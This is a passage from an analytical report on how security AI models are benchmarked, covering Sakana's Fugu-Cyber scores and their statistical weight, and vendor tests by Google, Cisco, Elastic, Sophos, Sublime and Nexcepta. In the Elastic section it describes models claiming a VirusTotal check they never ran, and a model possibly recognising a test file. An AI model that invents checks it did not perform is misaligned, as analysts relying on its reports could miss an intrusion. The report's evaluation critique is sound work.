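| CTI-REALM | 72.1 | 67.3 (GPT-5.5) | 68.5 |

Three of the four comparison figures match results that other companies had already published. The 85.6 appears in OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), which announced the full version of GPT-5.5-Cyber, a variant of GPT-5.5 for verified defenders that refuses fewer security requests. The 83.1 is Anthropic's CyberGym score for Mythos Preview. The 68.5 matches the top CTI-REALM score that Chakraborty and colleagues reported, 0.685 for the early snapshot.

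GPT-5.5's score of 67.3 on CTI-REALM is harder to trace. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention CTI-REALM, and the score can't come from Microsoft's ranking, because 0.673 would have placed in the top three, which are all Claude models. Sakana may have run the test itself, but its announcement doesn't say where the score came from. If Sakana did run it, this would be the fairest comparison in the chart, because Sakana could have used the same settings for both systems.

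Sakana describes both of Fugu-Cyber's results as comparable to those of GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos Preview, but the chart has no CTI-REALM score for GPT-5.5-Cyber. The two Mythos Preview scores probably come from different versions of the model, and Fugu-Cyber's 3.6-point lead on CTI-REALM is over the weaker version.

A newer Anthropic model, Claude Mythos 5, was also available for comparison. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports its CyberGym score as 83.8%. Using that score would have reduced Fugu-Cyber's lead over Anthropic from 3.8 points to 3.1 without changing the order.

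### Why 72.1% is not a success rate

Fugu-Cyber's 86.9% on CyberGym means it reproduced about 1,310 of 1,507 flaws. CTI-REALM's standard score is an average reward that includes partial credit, and the benchmark has no rule for counting a task as solved.

Sakana's 72.1% is almost certainly the average reward multiplied by 100, which would make it the same kind of number as Microsoft's 0.685. It is unlikely to be a success rate based on a threshold Sakana set itself. With 50 tasks, a success rate moves in steps of two percentage points, so it could be 72% or 74% but not 72.1%. With the 25-task version, the steps are four points. Pooling three runs of either version doesn't give 72.1% either. According to AgentPedia, the axis of Sakana's chart is labelled "Score", which is accurate for an average reward.

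Fugu-Cyber's 72.1% is a reward that includes up to 0.35 for how the agent worked, so a security team can't take it to mean that nearly three out of four rules work. If Fugu-Cyber earned the full 0.35, its rules added 0.371, almost the same as the 0.372 that Claude Opus 4.6 earned for detection. In that case, Fugu-Cyber's whole lead over Opus 4.6 would come from better process.

A perfect process score is unlikely, though. The highest process score in Microsoft's results was 0.287. If Fugu-Cyber matched it, its rules would have earned 0.434, a clear improvement on Opus 4.6. CTI-REALM's scoring program produces a separate score for each part of the reward, so Sakana could settle the question by publishing those scores.

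### What Sakana left out

The announcement gives no settings for either test. Most of them could change the scores:

| Missing detail | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| CTI-REALM task set | GPT-5-Mini scored 0.08 higher on all 50 tasks than on the 25-task version. |
| CTI-REALM scorer version | There were four versions by June 2026, although the changes seem to have had little effect. |
| LLM judge | The judge's grades decide about a quarter of the reward, and anyone running the test can choose another judge. |
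| Number of runs | An average of several runs is more reliable than one run, while the best of several is too high. |
| CyberGym tasks and attempts | A company can test a sample of the flaws or allow more than one attempt at each. |
| Limits | Users can raise CTI-REALM's limit of 70 messages. |
| Cost | A system that spends ten times as much for a few more points may not be worth buying. |
| Component models | Without them, nobody can tell how much the coordination adds. |

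The number of runs matters most on CTI-REALM, where Chakraborty and colleagues consider three runs ideal.

Sakana publishes its prices, which AgentPedia lists as $6 per million input tokens and $36 per million output tokens, with higher rates for very long inputs. At the basic input price, the 442,000 tokens that Claude Opus 4.5 used per CTI-REALM task would cost about $2.65, though output tokens would cost more and repeated input would cost less. Sakana hasn't published how many tokens Fugu-Cyber used, so its cost per task could be far higher.

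These omissions aren't evidence that Sakana's scores are wrong. OpenAI's announcement also gives no harness, budget or number of attempts for GPT-5.5-Cyber's 85.6%.

But Sakana had documented its testing much better a month before the launch, in the *Sakana Fugu Technical Report* (Tang, Cetin and colleagues, 2026) on two earlier systems, Fugu and Fugu-Ultra. An appendix describes how the team ran each of 11 benchmarks, where the comparison scores came from, and small repairs to the test software, such as one that stopped a programming test from rejecting valid answers. A similar page for CyberGym and CTI-REALM would answer most of the questions in the table.

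### A coordinated system against single models

Tang and colleagues describe two ways of coordinating models. In Fugu, a language model reads the request, and a small component attached to it scores the available models and passes the request to one of them. In a longer task, Fugu can choose a different model at each turn.

Fugu-Ultra instead writes a plan of up to five steps. Each step assigns a subtask to one model and specifies which earlier answers that model may see. The output of the last step becomes the reply. In one cipher-breaking test, Fugu-Ultra had Claude Opus 4.8 write a first version of the attack, then had GPT-5.5 redo the mathematics from the beginning. Sakana hasn't disclosed which of these designs Fugu-Cyber uses, if either.

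In June the available models included GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Fugu-Cyber draws on the same models, then GPT-5.5 is both one of its components and one of the models it is compared with in the CTI-REALM chart. A coordinated system should beat its best component by enough to justify the extra cost. Fugu-Cyber leads GPT-5.5 by 4.8 points on CTI-REALM. On CyberGym, the chart leaves out plain GPT-5.5, but OpenAI reports a score of 81.8% for it, which puts Fugu-Cyber 5.1 points ahead.

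Gains of this size fit Sakana's earlier results. Fugu-Ultra beat the best single model in its pool by 4.5 points on SWE-Bench Pro and 3.9 points on Terminal-Bench 2.1, both tests of programming and computer use. But it led by only 0.2 points on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and came second to GPT-5.5 on a test of finding information in long texts. If Fugu-Cyber can also call GPT-5.5-Cyber, coordination added only 1.3 points on CyberGym.

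A buyer can reasonably compare a coordinated system with a single model as long as cost and running time appear beside the scores, because a security team cares about the result, not how many models produced it. But Sakana argues more broadly in its technical report that coordination is a way to improve AI without training larger models. To test this, researchers would have to give the single models the same budget as the coordinated system, including the chance to check their work and try again.

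A modest amount of extra work could explain Fugu-Cyber's leads on CyberGym. GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6%, failing about 217 tasks. It would match Fugu-Cyber if it solved 9% of those on a second attempt. Plain GPT-5.5 would have to solve 28% of its failed tasks on a second attempt.

The number of attempts matters so much that Wang and colleagues list it beside each score on CyberGym's leaderboard. According to AgentPedia, the leaderboard counts a task as solved if any permitted attempt succeeds. Sakana may well have allowed only one attempt per task, but a coordinated system can have several models work on it within that attempt.

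CTI-REALM's message limit has a similar gap, because the harness can count only the messages it exchanges with Fugu-Cyber, not any that the component models send each other. A single model can also reason at length without using up the limit, but comparing total tokens would show which system did more work.

In a more equal comparison from the technical report, Fugu-Ultra and three single models each ran 123 experiments to improve the training of a small language model, using the same surrounding software. Fugu-Ultra reached an average error of 0.9774, compared with 0.9781 for the best single model. The standard deviation across three repeated runs was 0.0019 for Fugu-Ultra and 0.0011 for that model, so the lead of 0.0007 was smaller than the normal variation between runs. Training a small model has little in common with security work, but Fugu-Cyber's leads also need to be compared with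 the variation between runs.

Sakana could also have compared Fugu-Cyber with other coordinated systems. AgentPedia found two higher scores on CyberGym's leaderboard at the time of the launch, both from a single attempt per task. An agent system called Crystalline had 89.6%, and Microsoft's MDASH, which combines several models, had 88.4%. Sakana's chart includes neither. If AgentPedia read the leaderboard correctly, Sakana was wrong to call its CyberGym score state of the art once coordinated systems are counted.

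### A lead of about 20 tasks on CyberGym

Suppose Sakana and OpenAI both ran all 1,507 tasks once. Fugu-Cyber's lead of 1.3 points over GPT-5.5-Cyber is then about 20 tasks. Whether that could be luck depends on the standard error, the typical size of the chance variation in a score. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks:

standard error = √(*p* × (1 − *p*) ÷ *n*)

This gives 0.87 points for Fugu-Cyber and 0.90 for GPT-5.5-Cyber. If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is:

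√(0.87² + 0.90²) = 1.25 points

The lead is therefore about one standard error. Two equally good systems would differ by at least this much in roughly 30% of such comparisons. The 95% interval runs from Fugu-Cyber being 1.2 points worse to 3.8 points better. If Sakana tested Fugu-Cyber on only 300 tasks, as Wang and colleagues did with GPT-5, the lead would be even weaker evidence that Fugu-Cyber is better.

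The 3.8-point lead over Mythos Preview is nearly three standard errors, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. A difference in harnesses still could, as it probably explains the seven-point rise in Opus 4.6's score.

Treating the runs as independent wastes information, because both systems faced the same flaws. Tasks that both solved or both failed don't help to separate them. A paired comparison looks only at the tasks where the results differed. If Fugu-Cyber alone solved *b* tasks and GPT-5.5-Cyber alone solved *c*, the size of the lead in standard errors is:

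(*b* − *c*) ÷ √(*b* + *c*)

The published scores fix *b* − *c* at about 20 but leave *b* + *c* unknown. The table shows how much this matters:

| Only Fugu-Cyber solved | Only GPT-5.5-Cyber solved | Lead in standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 2.6 |
| 62 | 42 | 2.0 |
| 189 | 169 | 1.1 |

In the top row, the systems succeed and fail on almost all the same tasks, so a lead of 20 tasks would be good evidence that Fugu-Cyber is better. The bottom row is roughly what independent runs would produce, and the same lead would be weak evidence in that case. A list of solved tasks from each company would show which row is closest to the truth.

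Such lists would also let readers exclude the roughly 75 tasks with vague descriptions. Fugu-Cyber leads by 20 tasks, and if most of those extra successes came from the vague tasks, they could reflect lucky guesses about which flaw the description meant.

### A wider gap with weaker evidence on CTI-REALM

Fugu-Cyber's lead on CTI-REALM looks larger, at 3.6 points over Mythos Preview, but the evidence for it is weaker. In Microsoft's results for the leading models, the standard deviation of rewards across tasks was typically about 0.25, or 25 points. Over 50 tasks, that gives a standard error of about 3.5 points and a 95% margin of about 7 points either way. Fugu-Cyber's true average could therefore be anywhere from about 65 to 79, a range that includes both comparison scores. On the 25-task version, the margin would be about 10 points.

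If the two runs are independent, the standard error of the difference is about 5 points, so the lead is 0.7 standard errors. Two equally good systems would differ by at least this much in nearly half of comparisons. CTI-REALM would need about 370 tasks for a lead of this size to be significant at the usual 5% level.

Pairing the results could again help a great deal, because some tasks are hard for every model. Let *s* be the spread of rewards across tasks, assumed equal for both systems, and *c* the correlation between the two systems' rewards. Then:

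standard error of the difference = *s* × √(2 × (1 − *c*) ÷ *n*)

With *s* at 0.25 and 50 tasks, a correlation of 0.8 reduces the standard error from 5 points to 2.2, which makes the lead 1.6 standard errors. A correlation of 0.9 reduces it to 1.6 points, which would make the lead significant. So 50 tasks could be enough if both systems scored high and low on the same tasks. Nobody outside the two companies can check this without the individual rewards.

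Task-by-task results would also show where any improvement came from. Many security teams would benefit more from a system that improved mainly on cloud attacks, where earlier models scored lowest, than from one that did slightly better on easy Linux tasks.

These calculations measure only the effect of chance when both systems run under the same conditions. The real uncertainty is larger because the judges, limits and software versions may also differ.

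### Sakana's own caution

Sakana's wording is more careful than the chart might suggest. It calls the results comparable to those of the leading models and, in a caption, says that Fugu-Cyber matches them. This wording fits the statistics better than a claim that Fugu-Cyber beat those models would. But Sakana also describes both scores as state of the art, which many readers will take to mean first place.

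Sakana calls high scores "only the beginning of the story" and warns that models used on their own will produce false positives and struggle with the details of a live system. In its experience, large organisations also need security experts and access to their own source code. It recommends that specialised agents and people confirm that a flaw can be triggered before anyone proposes a fix.

The warning is sound, because neither benchmark measures false positives under production conditions. It also helps Sakana commercially, because the company sells the expertise and custom software it recommends. Simbian used a similar argument to promote its harness, but it was describing the failures of other companies' models, while Sakana was pointing out the limits of its own product.

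Some of this caution disappeared as the news spread. DoNews' automatically generated item *日本Sakana AI发布Fugu Cyber网络安全大模型* reported that Fugu-Cyber had surpassed GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos Preview, and repeated the term "success rate" for both scores.

### Outside checks since the launch

Other coverage was more sceptical. ThreatCluster's *Sakana AI Launches Fugu-Cyber with High Benchmark Scores Amid Scrutiny* (2026) summarises a TechTimes article from the day after the launch, which pointed out that Sakana had not disclosed its method. AgentPedia made the same criticism in more detail, but it had no access to Fugu-Cyber and did not repeat the tests.

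Sakana's access restrictions make it difficult to test its claims independently, although some control is sensible for a system that can reproduce software flaws. Customers must describe their intended use and get approval from Sakana's staff. According to AgentPedia, the usage policy at launch also required Sakana's written permission for testing or security evaluation, and the terms excluded users in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland.

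Even an approved tester might not be able to repeat the July result. Fugu-Cyber's component models can change while its name stays the same, so a later run might test a different system. For a rerun to test the same system, Sakana would have to record which models it used in July and keep them available.

No independent rerun seems to have appeared. A later version of Sakana AI's product page, *Sakana Fugu*, lists Fugu Cyber as one of four models but still links to the June technical report, which covers neither CyberGym nor CTI-REALM.

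In November, Sakana AI (2026) announced a Security Research Group, separate from its commercial business, that will publish "reproducible benchmarks" among other work. The group could start with Fugu-Cyber by publishing the settings and the result for each task. Because CyberGym and CTI-REALM are already public, outsiders could then check the statistics without access to the system.

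## Security companies that test their own models and products

Sakana AI tested Fugu-Cyber on benchmarks that other people had built, and Google and Cisco did the same when they launched their own models for security work. Other security companies write their own tests, often using customers' emails or incident records that outside researchers can't get. Writing the test gives a company more ways to make its product look good, but these tests can also show how well a model handles real work.

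### Google's scores for Sec-Gemini

In April 2025 Google announced Sec-Gemini v1, a version of its Gemini model connected to Google's threat intelligence and to OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software. Burzstein and Tishchenko (2025) report in *Google announces Sec-Gemini v1, a new experimental cybersecurity model* that the model beat others by at least 11% on CTIBench's multiple-choice questions and at least 10.5% on weakness mapping. They don't say whether these are percentage points, and they give no prompts, number of runs or other settings.

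*Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Base-8B Technical Report* (Kassianik, Saglam and colleagues, 2025), which introduced Cisco's first security model, lists Sec-Gemini's scores as 86.3% and 86.1%. Cisco ran the other models in the table ten times each and reports the spread of their results. It gives no spread for Sec-Gemini and notes that the model was in closed preview, so Cisco evidently copied the scores from Google.

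Burzstein and Tishchenko attribute Sec-Gemini's lead to its data sources. If the model could search these sources during the test, the comparison with models that answered from memory was uneven, because a vulnerability database can list each flaw's official class.

*Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (Levi, Ohayon and colleagues, 2025) also compares a model, IBM's CyberPal 2.0, with Sec-Gemini. The researchers work at IBM and disclose this as a conflict of interest. The largest version of CyberPal 2.0 scored 87.4% on weakness mapping, 1.3 points above Google's figure, and the paper ranks it first. But IBM seems to have run the test differently from others, since four unmodified open models scored 8 to 9 points higher in IBM's tests than in Cisco's. IBM's percentages also come in steps of 0.05, which a single run of 1,000 questions can't produce, so IBM may have used a larger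 set. The 1.3-point gap means very little unless Google tested in the same way.

Google gave only selected organisations access to Sec-Gemini, and neither Cisco nor IBM appears to have run it. Levi and colleagues complain that companies with closed security models sometimes "report only headline scores".

### Foundation-Sec and an outside rerun

Cisco's claims are easier to check because anyone can download its models. Cisco took Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, and trained it further on about 5 billion tokens of security text. Kassianik and colleagues describe the result, Foundation-Sec-8B, which continues a text but does not reliably follow instructions. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-8B-Instruct Technical Report* (Weerawardhena, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) describes a second version that does. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* describes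 a third version, which reasons before it answers.

Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) retested the first two versions of Cisco's model in *RedSage*. They work at universities in Abu Dhabi, Bonn and Milan and have a competing model, so they had no obvious reason to favor Cisco's. The table shows gains in percentage points over the matching version of Llama 3.1 8B, which they also tested.

| Version | Tester | Multiple choice | Gain | Weakness mapping | Gain |
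|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Cisco, April 2025 | 66.2% | 3.9 | 72.0% | 9.0 |
| Original | Suryanto and colleagues | 62.4% | 1.3 | 75.4% | 9.6 |
| Instruct | Cisco, August 2025 | 64.4% | 2.7 | 69.2% | 13.4 |
| Instruct | Cisco, January 2026 | 65.0% | 4.3 | 70.4% | 17.3 |
| Instruct | Suryanto and colleagues | 63.2% | 5.0 | 69.4% | 11.1 |
| Reasoning | Cisco, January 2026 | 69.1% | 8.3 | 75.3% | 22.2 |

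The outside scores mostly agree with Cisco's. Both reruns confirm a large gain on weakness mapping, but the original model's gain on multiple choice shrinks enough that it could be due to chance.

Llama 3.1 is a weak baseline, though. Suryanto and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B, a newer general model of the same size, which averaged 75.7% across nine security measures, against 75.4% for Cisco's Instruct version. Cisco's model scored 15 points higher on weakness mapping, but Qwen3 matched or beat it on seven of the other eight measures. A buyer who needs help with more than classifying flaws would gain little from Cisco's specialist training.

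Kassianik and colleagues also report that the original model beat OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini by 6.1 points on weakness mapping. Their model got five worked examples before each question and GPT-4o-mini got none, so part of the lead could come from the examples showing what an answer should look like.

The reasoning version's lead over GPT-5 shrank when Cisco used newer data. On the vulnerabilities in CTIBench, it scored 75.3% to GPT-5's 72.8%. Cisco then built a similar test from 3,000 more recent entries, and the two models were nearly level, at 70.4% and 70.1%. Cisco deserves credit for publishing both results, but it keeps the newer test private.

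A company's test settings can greatly affect a rival model's score. In August 2025 Cisco reported 66.4% on weakness mapping for DeepHat, a security model from another developer. In January 2026 it reported 43.4% for the same version. Cisco's new instructions told models to put the answer on the last line, and many of DeepHat's answers were invalid because they didn't follow this format. Suryanto and colleagues got 68.2% for DeepHat. Cisco explains the drop in a footnote and says it did not choose the format to favour any model. This is probably true, since the other models followed the instruction, but a reader who saw only the results table would think DeepHat much worse than it is.

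Weerawardhena and colleagues also searched public training sets for CTIBench questions. One set, Primus-Reasoning from the security company Trend Micro, contained between 75% and 92% of the weakness mapping questions, depending on the search method. Trend Micro's researchers had disclosed that they built it from CTIBench tasks. Cisco has published its testing software but not the training data for Foundation-Sec, so outsiders can't run the same search on that data.

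### A planted intrusion in a working product

Customers can't tell from an exam score how a model will behave inside the product they use. Elastic's security product includes an AI agent that can run on models from many companies. In August 2026 Elastic described how it compares more than two dozen of these models.

Elastic plants the traces of an intrusion in a live copy of its product. On a Windows server, a program called `BluetoothService.exe` that looks legitimate loads a malicious file, which gives the attacker a hidden way in. Each model then receives 21 prompts about this incident, three for each of seven kinds of task:

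- analysing an alert
- looking into a user or machine
- hunting through the logs
- writing a detection rule
- writing an automated workflow
- running the right existing workflow
- carrying out several steps in order

The three prompts for each task get harder. In the first prompt for alert analysis, the user attaches an alert and asks whether it is worrying. In the third, the user complains of "noise" on the server and asks whether the threat is real, which nudges the model towards dismissing it.

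Elastic gives every model the same data, instructions and tools, and the tools act on real systems. The model can look up a file on VirusTotal, find out who is on call, open a case and create a Slack channel for the response team. Elastic records every tool call with its inputs and results.

Elastic can use this record to tell when a model reports a check it never made. In one test, the model has to look up a malicious file's hash, a code that identifies the file, on VirusTotal. The record of a sample run includes the lookup, which found that 65 antivirus engines had flagged the file. Another model could write an equally confident verdict without using the tool, and someone who read only the two answers couldn't tell which model had checked. But the second model's record would contain no lookup, so Elastic would cap its mark at 6 out of 10.

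Elastic calls this rule "no tool call, no credit", but a model that invents a check can still score 6 out of 10. If a model scored 9 on 18 prompts and 6 on three others where it invented the check, its average would still be about 8.6. A SOC would need to see the number of invented checks next to the average, because one false "clean" verdict could hide an intrusion.

The judge, who can be a person or a language model, scores both the quality of the answer and the choice of tools. A program first replaces the models' names with letters and removes clues to their identity. Crashes and timeouts are counted separately, so they don't lower the quality score. When a model writes a workflow, Elastic also runs it to see whether it works. Elastic describes no such check for detection rules, so a judge might approve a rule that misses the attack it was written to detect, as one did in CTI-REALM.

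The planted file has the hash of the EICAR test file, a harmless file that antivirus programs flag by agreement. This keeps VirusTotal's verdict stable, but a model might recognise the well-known hash and suspect a test, or even argue correctly that the file is harmless. A more serious gap is that the intrusion is always real, so a model that treated every alert as an attack would probably lose few marks.

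Elastic runs two other tests without the agent. In the first, a model receives about 95 alerts from eight separate intrusions and has to sort them into eight attacks. It loses marks for missing an attack, merging two or splitting one. The second tests whether a model can translate 52 detection rules from Splunk's format into Elastic's. A full translation earns 1 point, a partial one 0.5 and a failure 0:

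score = 10 × total points ÷ 52

A model with 30 full and 12 partial translations would score 6.9. Thirty-three of the rules make the task harder because they consist only of a reference to a macro, which is search text stored elsewhere. The model has to find the macro and translate its contents.

Elastic publishes the models' scores in a separate table that it keeps updating. The main finding in its article is that the ranking changes with the task. A model that is excellent at open-ended hunting can be mediocre at choosing the right tools for a multi-step response. The finding may be right, but with three prompts per task, some changes in rank would happen by chance. Berriche and colleagues found the opposite pattern in exams.

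### Sophos and the use of real incidents

Elastic used an invented intrusion because real telemetry is noisy, private and hard to reproduce. The security company Sophos instead used cases from its own security operations center (SOC), which monitors customers' systems. Sophos' *Benchmarking the Security Capabilities of Large Language Models* covers 14 models from the time of GPT-4 and Llama 2, so the scores are only of historical interest.

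In the first of three tests, models turned 100 plain-English questions about logs into database queries. GPT-4 got 88% right and three other models each got 85%, a lead of three queries. GPT-4 also helped judge whether a query was equivalent to the expected one.

In the second test, models summarized 310 real incidents. GPT-4 again did best, but the reference summaries were its own drafts, which Sophos's analysts had corrected. Sophos acknowledges that this gave GPT-4 an unfair advantage on some measures.

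In the third test, models rated the severity of more than 3,300 real cases on a five-level scale. None reached 30% accuracy or did usefully better than guessing. Accuracy rose to 50% when Sophos instead used an older GPT-3 model to convert the alerts into numbers for classification. An outside researcher would struggle to build such a test, because it needs thousands of cases that analysts have already closed. The data is valuable because it is private, but that privacy also prevents others from repeating the work. Sophos showed only parts of the summaries to protect its customers.

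### Email rules written by people and by ADÉ

Sublime Security sells email protection. Its system ADÉ (Autonomous Detection Engineer) examines a malicious email, searches existing rules, and writes a new rule that a person then reviews. *Evaluating LLM Generated Detection Rules in Cybersecurity* (Bertiger, Filar and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by Sublime staff, compares ADÉ's rules with those of the company's own experts.

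They took a human-written rule out of ADÉ's knowledge base and gave ADÉ one email that the rule would have caught. ADÉ wrote a replacement, and the researchers ran both rules on about 45,000 emails that had reached Sublime over 14 days. Experts had labelled the relevant emails as malicious or harmless. Each rule's score is the average of two shares:

score = ½ × (malicious emails flagged ÷ all emails flagged + malicious emails flagged by no other rule ÷ all emails flagged)

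The first share is precision. The second is higher when a rule catches emails that Sublime's other rules miss, which is more useful to a defender than catching the same email twice. The totals below cover all 11 pairs of rules in the results. An email counts more than once if several rules flagged it.

| Measure | Human rules | ADÉ's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Emails flagged | 3,411 | 756 |
| Malicious emails flagged | 3,345 | 740 |
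| False alarms | 66 | 16 |
| Precision | 98.1% | 97.9% |
| Average score | 0.86 | 0.83 |

ADÉ's rules nearly matched the experts' average score but flagged only 22% as many malicious emails. This was possible because the score leaves out recall. On fake voicemail notices, for example, the expert's rule flagged 304 malicious emails and 40 harmless ones and scored 0.83. ADÉ's rule flagged six emails, all malicious, and scored 0.92. Most defenders would prefer the expert's rule, especially since Sublime's rules usually prompt further checks instead of blocking an email.

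Bertiger and colleagues left out recall because nobody knows how many attacks got past every rule. They could still have reported how many of the emails caught by the human rule were also caught by ADÉ's. They point out that ADÉ's rules are narrower, and they call the comparison "somewhat apples to oranges" because ADÉ had one email to work from and the experts had seen many. ADÉ raised many fewer false alarms in total, as they say, but false alarms made up about 2% of flagged emails for both ADÉ and the experts.

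A second measure, brittleness, estimates how easily an attacker could evade a rule. A program reads the rule and compares *R*, its credit for flexible conditions such as the sender's reputation, with *P*, its penalties for exact matches on things an attacker can easily change, such as a domain name:

brittleness = 100 ÷ (1 + e^(*k* × (*R* ÷ *P* − *x*₀)))

The constants *k* and *x*₀ set the steepness and midpoint of the scale. Lower scores are better, and ADÉ averaged 69.1 while the experts averaged 68.8. These scores show that ADÉ's rules and the experts' rules use similar kinds of conditions, but nobody tried to evade the rules. The researchers plan to test them against altered emails.

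Each ADÉ rule cost between $1.51 and $5.13 in model fees and took one to three attempts to pass a syntax check. The cost excludes human review time.

The paper lists 18 rules for testing but reports results for only 11, without explaining the difference. It also doesn't say whether ADÉ could search the test emails while improving its rules. If ADÉ could, its low number of false alarms would be less impressive. The abstract describes the testing framework as open source, but the main text says only that Sublime plans to release it.

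Chakraborty and colleagues classify Sublime's work as a test of rule writing in isolation, unlike CTI-REALM, which tests the whole process of turning a threat report into a detection rule. But Sublime tested its rules on real, labeled traffic, which CTI-REALM did not do.

### Sigma-Hunter and a judge that is also a competitor

The US company Nexcepta, with funding from the US Navy, built a model for analysts whose networks are cut off from the internet. In *Sigma-Hunter*, Davaslioglu and Kompella (2026) collected 3,635 rules from the public Sigma collection and turned them into 7,663 training and test examples. They put all examples from the same rule in either the training set or the test set, so that the model was not tested on rules it had trained on. They acknowledge that near-copies of a rule may still appear in both sets.

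They trained two open models, Mistral 7B and Phi-4, and tested them on 188 rules that they had held back. The table shows scores out of 10:

| Model | Valid syntax | Detection logic | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigma-Hunter (Mistral) | 9.29 | 8.04 | 8.17 |
| Sigma-Hunter (Phi-4) | 8.17 | 8.01 | 8.03 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.08 | 7.83 | 7.88 |
| Llama 4 | 9.09 | 6.98 | 7.36 |
| Phi-4, untrained | 7.89 | 6.20 | 6.82 |
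| Gemma 3 4B | 7.64 | 3.83 | 5.28 |
| Mistral 7B, untrained | 3.84 | 3.56 | 4.61 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.02 | 3.29 | 3.83 |

"Untrained" means not trained on the Sigma examples. Training helped with more than formatting, since Phi-4's score for detection logic rose by 1.8 points while its syntax score barely rose. In one task, the rule had to detect someone using the program `curl.exe` to read a local file. Sigma-Hunter's rule checked for both the program and the text `file:///`. Both models' rules had perfect syntax, but GPT-OSS-20B's checked only for the text, so it would also match harmless programs that use it.

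The task is much easier than writing a rule from a threat report, because each prompt contains the log source, the names of the fields to check, some of the values to look for, and the logic that joins the conditions. The model mostly has to combine these. Davaslioglu and Kompella acknowledge this and call the task guided generation.

GPT-OSS-20B was also the LLM judge. Any bias towards its own answers would have hurt Sigma-Hunter, so it wouldn't explain Sigma-Hunter's first place. But the judge was also given the original rule, and Sigma-Hunter had learned to write in the style of the collection that rule came from. A rule that detected the attack in a different way might have scored lower. The average also leaves out answers that the judge couldn't score, which can raise the average of a model that often fails to produce a rule.

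Sigma-Hunter leads GPT-OSS-20B by only 0.29 points. If the scores had a standard deviation of two points, the lead would be about 1.4 standard errors, too small to rule out chance. The baselines include none of the leading commercial models. That is a fair choice for disconnected networks, but it means the comparison doesn't show how far Sigma-Hunter trails the best models.

Nobody ran the rules on logs, and no detection engineer checked the judge's scores. Such a check is feasible. At IBM, Levi and colleagues had 30 security experts write 115 questions and found that their judge, OpenAI's o3, agreed with human experts in 80% of comparisons, and in more than 90% when it also received reference documents.

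### Who built, ran and repeated each test

| Model or product | Test built by | Test run by | Public | Outside rerun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sec-Gemini | Alam and colleagues | Google | questions | none known |
| Foundation-Sec | Alam and colleagues | Cisco | questions, models, testing software | yes, for two of three versions |
| Models in Elastic's agent | Elastic | Elastic | method, some prompts, scores | none known |
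| Models tested by Sophos | Sophos | Sophos | method, scores | none known |
| ADÉ | Sublime | Sublime | human rules, results | none known |
| Sigma-Hunter | Nexcepta | Nexcepta | source rules, method, scores | none known |

Cisco had as much to gain from a high score as Google did, but its results deserve more trust than Google's because other people could download the models, and those who did got similar scores. However, CTIBench scores are weak evidence of how well a model would handle a customer's own logs.

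The companies' conflicts of interest also differ. Sublime and Nexcepta tested their own products. Elastic and Sophos mainly compared other companies' models, so they had less reason to favour a particular one, although Elastic benefits if readers conclude that its agent works well.

Customers' emails and incidents have to stay private, but a company can make its results easier to check. Sublime could publish a numbered list showing how each email was labelled and which rules flagged it, without including the emails' text. It could also let outside researchers run a competing agent on the emails inside its systems. Its human-written rules are already public, so another organisation with labelled email could repeat the comparison.

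Companies also employ the analysts who would use these models. Sophos's analysts corrected summaries and Sublime's experts labelled emails, but none of the companies measured whether analysts worked faster or missed fewer attacks with a model's help. They could measure this by giving the model to some shifts and not others, then comparing how long each group took to close cases and how many mistakes a later review found.
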